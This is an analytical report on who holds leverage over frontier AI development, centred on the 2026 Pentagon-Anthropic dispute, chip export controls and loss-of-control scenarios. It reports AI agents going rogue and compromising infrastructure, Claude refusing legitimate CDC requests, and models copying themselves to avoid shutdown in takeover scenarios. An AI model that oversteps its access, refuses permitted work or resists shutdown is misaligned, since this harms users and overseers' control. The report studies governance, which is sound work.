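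Supporters of the export controls had the stronger argument. DeepSeek's R1 showed that a talented team could do a lot with a limited number of American chips, but it didn't show that more chips wouldn't have helped. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, was well placed to know whether they would have.

Few American decisions can be traced to DeepSeek with confidence. The clearest are the bans on its app on government devices, which several federal agencies and states introduced within weeks. The April restriction on the H20 is more important but less certain. Calls to restrict the chip grew after R1 came out, and Moolenaar's committee published its investigation of DeepSeek the day after Nvidia disclosed the new licence requirement. But the government told Nvidia it was worried about Chinese supercomputers, and Biden's officials had faced similar calls before R1 existed. If DeepSeek did contribute,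 its success at first made American policy towards China harsher for three months.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, but they led among models that anyone can download. The US administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

### Why American approval bought so little

After Washington allowed H20 sales, China told its companies to stop buying Nvidia's products, Digital Watch reports. Beijing treated the H200 in much the same way. A sale needs permission from both governments, so China can veto it just as the United States can.

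By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. If all ten had the full allowance, the total would be about a million. In July, The Information reported that Beijing might let in fewer than 200,000, for training models only, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips where possible.

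By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

Chinese companies still badly wanted Nvidia's chips. On the unofficial market, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. By holding these companies back, Beijing somewhat hindered China's own AI development, which makes its stated aim of self-reliance easier to believe. The day Huang resigned, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's progress in science and technology relied on "independent innovation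 and open cooperation" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, in the state-run *Global Times*).

China's import limits also make American chips less useful to Washington in negotiations. Washington can't get much in return for H200s that Beijing won't let in, and China can't become dependent on them. Refusing H200s does less to protect Beijing from restrictions on chipmaking equipment or on the newest chips, which it might well accept if Washington offered them.

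### How long the leverage could last

Every time China withholds rare earths, it gives other countries a stronger reason to find them elsewhere. After China cut off Japan's supplies during a dispute in 2010, Japan began looking for other sources, and it has since reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. This supports the view that China's leverage is temporary, but it also suggests that the leverage fades slowly, since Japan still gets most of its imports from China more than a decade later.

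Progress will probably be uneven. Sanderson doubted that neodymium, the main rare earth in most strong magnets, was in short supply outside China. Dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets withstand heat, are harder to replace and are among the seven elements that still need Chinese licences. A new American magnet plant would be of limited use in a dispute if it still had to get those two from China.

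American leverage over chips may be temporary for the same reason. Jack Burnham, a researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Fox Business in 2025 that China would rely on American chips only until its own became more cost-effective. Each government is trying to end its dependence on supplies the other can withhold, and nobody knows which will do so first.

Trump and Xi both seem to expect to gain by waiting. Edgard Kagan, a former White House official, said in AsiaOne's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) that Trump believes the United States will get stronger over time, while Xi believes it is in "hurtling decline". If both leaders overestimate what they will gain by waiting, they may reject even a permanent settlement that would leave both countries better off. A two-month truce is much easier to accept because neither has to give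 up the advantage he expects to have later.

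## What the Pentagon can demand of AI companies it buys from

China made American chips less useful to Washington in negotiations by refusing to buy them. The Pentagon's ordinary leverage over AI developers also comes from being a customer, which can offer more money for better terms or buy elsewhere. A customer that threatens to leave a supplier worse off than if they had never done business is threatening punishment, which goes beyond ordinary leverage. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made such a threat to Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth carried out the threat, but Anthropic kept both restrictions.

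### Why the money was weak leverage

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI deleted those words that month but still told customers not to develop weapons with its models. In June, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November, and in February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The big Pentagon contracts came later, so the companies probably made these changes to attract a future customer rather than under pressure from an existing one.

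In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

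Anthropic's two-year contract was worth at most $100 million a year, roughly 0.7% of the $14 billion or so that Anthropic gave as its annual revenue rate in February 2026. OpenAI was earning about $10 billion a year in mid-2025, so even the full $200 million in a single year would have been 2% of its revenue. For Google's parent company, with revenue of $350 billion in 2024, it would have been less than 0.1%. Only xAI, which reportedly expected about $500 million in revenue in 2025, stood to gain a large share of its income from such a contract.

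A developer could therefore afford to lose the contract, but the Pentagon could not quickly replace Anthropic. The Pentagon's security agency had spent 18 months vetting the company before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and defence contractors had built Claude into their own products. In *AI 2027*, the government uses a Pentagon contract to control OpenBrain. The real contract gave the government much less control, which may be why Hegseth turned to other powers.

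### The ultimatum of February 2026

The best account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two that had always applied to the Pentagon. It refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee, or lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough.

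On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, kept exchanging polite emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, while both sides argued their case in public.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous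 to use and too important to do without.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Soon afterwards Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

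The formal paperwork followed on 3 March and rested partly on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. Yet on the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael may have seen the designation as a way to get a better deal. Lin thought officials were prepared to make a quiet deal once they had publicly punished Anthropic for criticising them. Either explanation makes it hard to believe that Michael feared Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

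### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post. The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines but would protect them in other ways. The contract cited existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would also keep the models in the cloud, run its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances.

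In a leaked memo to Anthropic's employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He had a motive to disparage a competitor that had just replaced his company, but his criticism of the contract has some merit. A customer entitled to every lawful use gives up nothing by promising to obey the law, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. OpenAI's technical safeguards could be more effective, because a model can refuse a request even if the contract allows it. The Pentagon had an interest in weakening those safeguards too. The Intercept reported, in a companion to Biddle's article, that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely say no.

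On 2 March, after much criticism, OpenAI said that the contract would also bar the Pentagon from intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Within days of blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon had accepted wording close to one of the company's two restrictions. The clause was weaker than Anthropic's because it covered only intentional surveillance and tied the ban to existing law. Still, the Pentagon can hardly have found a clause of this kind unacceptable in itself.

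OpenAI's agreement gave the Pentagon a better alternative to Anthropic, but the Pentagon would probably have broken with Anthropic without it. Trump and Hegseth had acted against Anthropic before OpenAI's announcement, and xAI had already agreed to put its Grok models on classified systems. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's restrictions, Hegseth would have had much less leverage, because he could not have told Amodei that other vendors were ready to accept the Pentagon's terms.

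### How the label reaches beyond defence sales

Congress created the power to exclude suppliers as "supply chain risks" because it worried that foreign spies and other hostile groups could tamper with military computer systems. Hegseth used this power against Anthropic under two laws. One, from 2010, covers national security systems, such as those that run weapons or handle intelligence. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

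A designation affects many companies besides the one it names. A contractor that uses Claude to write software for a weapons system has to switch to another model or risk losing the work. On 5 March the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. Mayer Brown (2026) advised contractors to review their contracts for supply-chain clauses and warned that government customers or larger contractors might tell them to stop using Anthropic's products on affected work.

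Hegseth's announcement went much further than either law. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, so his ban on "any commercial activity", taken literally, would have forced them to choose between the US military and Anthropic. Anthropic might not have survived without their computing power and marketplaces.

Most customers could not know how literally to take Hegseth's words. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been twenty times the cost of losing the Pentagon contract for a year. Anthropic had a reason to give the court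 a high estimate, but the government did not rebut it.

### What the courts left the Pentagon

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts because challenges under the 2018 law go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin heard the rest in San Francisco. On 26 March she suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

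On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and agreed to hear the case quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a war than to Anthropic's side, which they described as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. Lin had already blocked the wider measures, which limited the damage the second designation could do.

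In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied the company a chance to respond beforehand, and misused the 2010 law. Two weeks later Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because the D.C. Circuit had not suspended the other designation, which he called the more important one. The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

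| The Pentagon's or president's measure | What it can cost a developer | Legal position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's own contracts | The Pentagon's business | No ruling prevents it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Any part in national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Sales to the Pentagon, and to contractors for use in Pentagon work | Upheld, but Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
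| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Every customer, investor and supplier that also works for the military | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Every federal customer | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |

The courts therefore took away, at least for now, the threats that could have damaged Anthropic most, but the Pentagon kept one that can still hurt a company with many defence customers.

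The two courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin did not think a company became an adversary by insisting on contract terms. The 2018 law covers "any person", including one who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, with or without bad intentions. The majority cared about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

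In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had meant the law to stop deceptive acts by hostile parties. She wrote that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). If the majority's reading stands, the Pentagon can make the same threat to any supplier whose terms it considers unreasonably restrictive, even if the supplier has been open about them.

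### Whether a vendor's terms should bind the military

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials, not AI companies, should decide which lawful missions AI may serve. Voters elect the president and Congress, which writes the laws on surveillance and war, but they did not elect Dario Amodei. On this view, Congress should change the surveillance laws if they are out of date, and a company that decides how the government may lawfully use its product acquires some of the government's power without answering to voters.

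There is also a practical argument that the military can't plan an operation around software that might fail because of its maker's rules. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. The D.C. Circuit majority took this kind of risk seriously, referring to the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a similar point about vendors that reserve control over lawful military uses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026).

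Anthropic responds that declining a sale doesn't take any decision away from the government. The Pentagon could buy another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Companies turn down work for many reasons, and the government may then choose not to hire them. But if it can also frighten away their other customers, they are no longer free to refuse. Anthropic also claimed to know more than the Pentagon about what Claude could do reliably, which is plausible because it built and tested the model.

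The evidence on the practical risk is mixed. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or switch it off. Its restrictions on military use were only terms in a contract. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but in his second declaration a week later he discussed only the danger from future updates, which the Pentagon could test before installing. But the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nobody showed that it was deliberate, but the refusals are evidence that a developer's safety choices can accidentally interfere with legitimate government work.

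The Pentagon's arguments are strong reasons to buy from another supplier, but much weaker reasons to penalise companies that use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic's argument is weakest where the military has no substitute ready, because a supplier's refusal during a war could then amount to a veto. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael himself said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute.

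### What the pressure achieved

The Pentagon got most of what it wanted from Anthropic through ordinary negotiation. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, and the company was willing to give up most of the remaining restrictions. It kept the last two despite the threat of punishment. By Dahl's measure, Hegseth had very little power over that decision, because Anthropic refused to drop them before the ultimatum and still refused after it.

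One reason may be that Anthropic's leaders cared more about these restrictions than about the money. They told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose" of the company. Another may be that giving in publicly would have damaged Anthropic with its employees and with customers who had chosen it for its caution. The government later weakened its own threat by arguing in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin concluded from this that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have been enough for Anthropic to escape punishment. Hegseth had offered exactly that bargain three days earlier, but the government's later argument gives companies less reason to believe the next such offer.

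The Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on the department's work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In September Anthropic still put the cost of the supply-chain risk designation at billions of dollars, although nobody outside the company can check how many customers left or never signed because of it. The lost business did not cripple the company or prevent its huge share sale in November.

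Anthropic also gained some attention and goodwill. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps the weekend after the break. Some parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. By April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. The government apparently wanted some of Anthropic's products enough to make an exception to its own warnings.

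The Pentagon had more success with Anthropic's competitors. Google, OpenAI and xAI all expanded their work for it, and ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The treatment of Anthropic may have discouraged them from asking for more. But xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before the ultimatum, and OpenAI could hardly have negotiated its whole agreement in the few hours after Hegseth's post. Competition for the work Anthropic was about to lose is at least as good an explanation.

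### How long the military needed Claude

Anthropic's own leverage came from Claude being hard to replace, and it lasted for much of 2026. When the United States went to war with Iran the day after Trump's order, Claude was still part of Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that sorts and analyses military intelligence. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that Maven had switched months earlier.

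The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, a month or two later than planned because so many systems contained it, 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok far faster. Both men had reasons to describe the switch as painless, and neither published test results, but the Pentagon did complete it during a war.

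One official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government computers. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of AI agents and email access, so the difference reflects the government's systems more than the models.

The legal result is less settled than the practical one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and 17 former officials from both parties supported the request in a brief warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

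Even a complete victory in court would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again. Michael now wants several models available at all times, so that the military can switch whenever one falls behind. With those alternatives, another developer's refusal would disrupt the Pentagon much less than Anthropic's did, and the Pentagon would have less need to punish the developer. Developers could recover some leverage if several refused the same use, but each would know that the others could take its contracts by giving in.

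## What AI companies decide alone, and whether public episodes are a fair test

The disputes over AI from 2023 to 2026 can tell us who would have decisive leverage in a loss-of-control crisis only if four premises hold:

1. The people and organisations in these disputes are the kind that would matter in such a crisis.
2. They will have roughly the same leverage over one another when AI is more capable and more is at stake.
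3. The disputes are a fair sample of the important decisions about AI.
4. We can tell afterwards who was pivotal.

The weakest premise is that public episodes are a fair sample of the decisions AI companies make. Companies make many decisions that nobody outside hears about, and outsiders probably have the least influence over those.

Suppose a developer makes 100 important decisions in a year. Ten turn into public disputes, and outsiders change the result of six. The other 90 stay inside the company, and outsiders change the result of one. Anyone who studied only the disputes would conclude that outsiders change the result 60% of the time, when the true figure is 7%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but two decisions from 2026 suggest that public disputes do overstate outsiders' influence.

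### Who could have changed the Mythos decision

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed the White House, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic said it withheld the model because of its "large increase in capabilities". The company's safety policy did not require the restriction.

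Anthropic also chose who could use the model. Its *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Five of the eleven (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom) also invest in Anthropic or supply it. These companies run so much of the world's software and hardware that almost any sensible list would have included them, so their selection is weak evidence that Anthropic was favouring its backers.

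The US government had to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, like everyone else. Amodei met officials on 17 April while the administration was seeking wider use of the model (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026)). Later that month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new participants with the government (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

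Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company invited about 150 more organisations in June. The White House may have delayed the expansion by about a month or influenced who was invited, but it evidently didn't keep the list short.

By June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, to the general public. The government then turned to export controls, a stronger tool. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and that the company responded by switching both models off for everyone. Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic thought the workaround was too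 narrow to justify a recall.

The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic therefore decided alone in April partly because the government had not yet used this power. Since June, every developer has had to consider that the government might stop a release. Stopping Anthropic from building Mythos would have been much harder, because hardly anyone outside the company knew about the model until it existed.

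### Whether to release the strongest models at all

By November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether they could safely release their best models to anyone. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described debates over keeping future frontier models for internal use, or no longer training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, but neither company denied the debates in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back" even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training of a recent model to improve security.

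Outsiders' powers depend heavily on which of these options a company takes.

| Company's choice | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|
| Release the model to the public | Washington can restrict access, and the European Commission can keep the model off the EU market |
| Share it with selected partners | Washington can restrict access or oppose additions to the list |
| Use it only inside the company | Washington can bar foreign staff from using it, and California receives a summary of the company's own risk assessment |
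| Stop training new models | Rivals can overtake the company, and investors can put their money elsewhere |

Most of the rules that governments wrote for products don't apply to a model that a company keeps internal. Keeping it internal does little to reduce the risk that takeover scenarios describe, since Agent-4 in *AI 2027* does its damage from inside the company. Anthropic also told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

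California's requirement that companies report on internal use helps, but it works only if the company notices the problem and reports it honestly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face break-in, and mentions recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped to handle such events.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports with some text redacted. Its report on Mythos Preview described a useful check on the redactions, though one that Anthropic runs itself: its technical staff could read the redacted text, some outside reviewers would too, and Anthropic would ask those reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

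### What limits a company that decides alone

Developers can face outside pressure even when they alone decide. A company may hold back a release because it can guess who would object. After the order of 12 June, Anthropic and OpenAI both had reason to fear another order if a release went wrong. That fear may explain some of the caution in November, although the people who spoke to Mills were mainly worried about controlling the models.

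Rivals limit what an AI company's leaders can decide alone. *AI 2027* gave its leading company a head start of three to nine months, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real gap between the top American developers at zero to two months. If one of them stopped and the others carried on, another would have a comparable model within about two months. Anthropic's leaders can decide whether the company builds its next model, but on this estimate they can delay the technology itself only briefly.

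In its blueprint for federal regulation, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab". This position is reasonable, and also convenient for a company that doesn't want to slow down alone.

Because of this selection problem, public episodes can't show that outsiders usually decide. They are better evidence of what happens once outsiders have found out about a decision and have time to respond.

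### Whether resignations changed anything

Employees who disagree with a secret decision can leave and talk about the risks in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

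Hubinger's reply is good evidence that insiders share the concern, because it is an admission against his employer's interest. There is much less evidence that the resignation changed what Anthropic did. Eleven weeks later, the employees who spoke to Mills still feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

Any effect on Congress is also hard to find. Six days after the resignation, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported no agreement on what to do, though bipartisan talks were under way in the Senate commerce committee. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, one policy analyst complained that the same committee had "zero hearings on AI scheduled for the next four months" and was prioritizing a bill on college sports. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence that month, but Irwin (2026), in *Congress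 goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, had already covered the bill on 4 September, so Coxon's resignation can't have prompted it.

Trump's accord with the AI companies came three weeks after the resignation. The publicity may have helped bring it about, as may the Hugging Face hack, which had been worrying people since July. In October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, where representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was (Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). The hearing made the companies face hard questions in public, but a city council has little authority over how they train models.

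Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI had a slower effect. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says he left because he had lost confidence in the company and wanted to speak more freely. He went on to lead the team behind *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance has read, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Kokotajlo reached a larger audience than most researchers do by staying, but reading the scenario doesn't commit Vance to acting on it.

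OpenAI's staff had far more leverage in 2023 than a researcher who resigns alone, because nearly all of them threatened to leave together and Microsoft had promised them jobs. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A joint threat to stop work, unlike this request, would have tested their leverage over their own employers.

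### When AI systems are parties to the dispute

Boards, presidents and cloud companies would probably all matter in a loss-of-control crisis, but the premise about actors leaves out the AI systems. Nobody had to bargain with a model in 2023, whereas in *AI 2027* the models negotiate treaties.

Kokotajlo told the Senate subcommittee that once AIs do the research, people would be "like the board of directors to a company composed entirely of AIs". The comparison is alarming given what happened to OpenAI's board, which had the formal power it needed but not the cooperation. Although everyone involved was human, the episode may therefore be a better guide to an AI takeover than it appears.

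The OpenAI episode is still an imperfect guide to an AI model's leverage, because the employees and the model would have different outside options. The employees needed another company to hire them. A model that has copied itself to other computers wouldn't need anyone to hire it, but one that hasn't may have no alternative if people switch it off.

### How leverage could move as AI improves

The premise that leverage will stay much the same already looks doubtful. In early 2025 the Trump administration was removing restrictions on AI, and by June 2026 it was taking models offline. More capable models gave officials a reason to use powers they had left unused.

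Employees may lose leverage as officials gain it. Kokotajlo testified that AIs already write almost all the code at the leading developers. If AIs take over the rest of the research too, a company could keep operating without most of its staff, and an employee revolt like OpenAI's would no longer threaten it. Compute suppliers would be in a better position, since automated researchers need more compute than human researchers do.

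A crisis could also be over in hours, before most of the people involved in earlier disputes could act. Those disputes show roughly how quickly each of these people can act.

| Who acted | What they did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Washington's order | Switched off two models | About seven hours at most |
| Microsoft | Prepared a subsidiary for OpenAI's staff | About 32 hours after Altman's dismissal |
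| OpenAI's staff | Threatened to leave | Three days after the dismissal |
| A federal judge | Suspended most of the measures against Anthropic | 27 days |
| California | Replaced the bill Newsom had vetoed | One year |
| Congress | Passed a major law on frontier models | Had not done so by 4 December 2026 |

In a crisis lasting only a few hours, almost no one except the company, its cloud supplier and the president would have time to act. Many takeover scenarios assume something close to this. But courts and legislatures can influence such a crisis in advance by deciding what companies must have ready. For example, California's SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of certain large models to be able to shut them down, and no legislature could impose that requirement within a few hours.

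Not every scenario has such a short crisis. In *AI 2027*, weeks pass between the safety team's warning and the committee's vote, which is long enough for a judge to issue an order. Kokotajlo's testimony raises the possibility that people will not notice a misaligned AI until it is too late. In that case nobody would make a deliberate choice during the crisis, and the important decisions would be earlier ones about testing and monitoring.

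### Emergency powers

A frightened government might also take powers it has never used. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, argues that Washington could already make American companies slow down with little preparation. Its simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving any frontier model, including internal ones. The government could, for example, require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would leave none for training.

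A longer-lasting version would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Outside auditors with extensive access would check the figures. Rules like these would give outsiders power over many decisions that companies now make alone.

The June order gives some support to the view that Washington can act fast. But Anthropic obeyed, so the Commerce Department never had to intervene in any computer systems itself. Enforcing a pause on a company that resisted, or that had lost control of its own models, would take technical staff who understood its systems. Emergency laws can expand a president's formal authority overnight, but finding auditors would take longer. Officials might also disagree about using their powers, as they did when Lutnick stalled the chip restrictions.

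The AI Futures Project seems to have revised its view of how government would get involved. *AI 2040* puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be better to start with domestic regulation. Kokotajlo said much the same in the July podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, reasoning that China's progress depends largely on America's, so slowing America would also slow China. *AI 2040* gives its plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, so the group evidently thinks Washington could take charge but doubts that it will.

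### Secrets that nobody has leaked

Secrecy makes the sampling problem worse. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in May 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until September. Kokotajlo told senators that there had been several incidents with rogue groups of AI agents, and that one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR, which evaluates AI models, could investigate only one of the incidents and had six days on site.

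The gap between what AI companies have and what the public can use may also be growing. In early 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's review guessed that customers got the best coding agents about a month after the developers' own staff. By November, Mills's sources described internal models "far more powerful" than the public ones. *AI 2027* had predicted a gap like this.

These secrets came out through leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries, often within months, but there is no way to estimate how many others companies have kept. Those could show that outsiders matter less than the public disputes suggest.

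### How obvious the outcomes were at the time

Hindsight casts doubt on whether we can tell who was pivotal. Once we know that Altman returned, Microsoft's job offer looks bound to succeed, and we easily forget that the directors could have held out. People close to events found them much harder to interpret. Kai Zenner's estimate of the EU AI Act's chances swung widely within a week, and reporters described Altman as working for Microsoft the day before the settlement that brought him back.

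Process tracing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and some of the judgements about pivotal actors in 2026 rest on a few anonymous sources.

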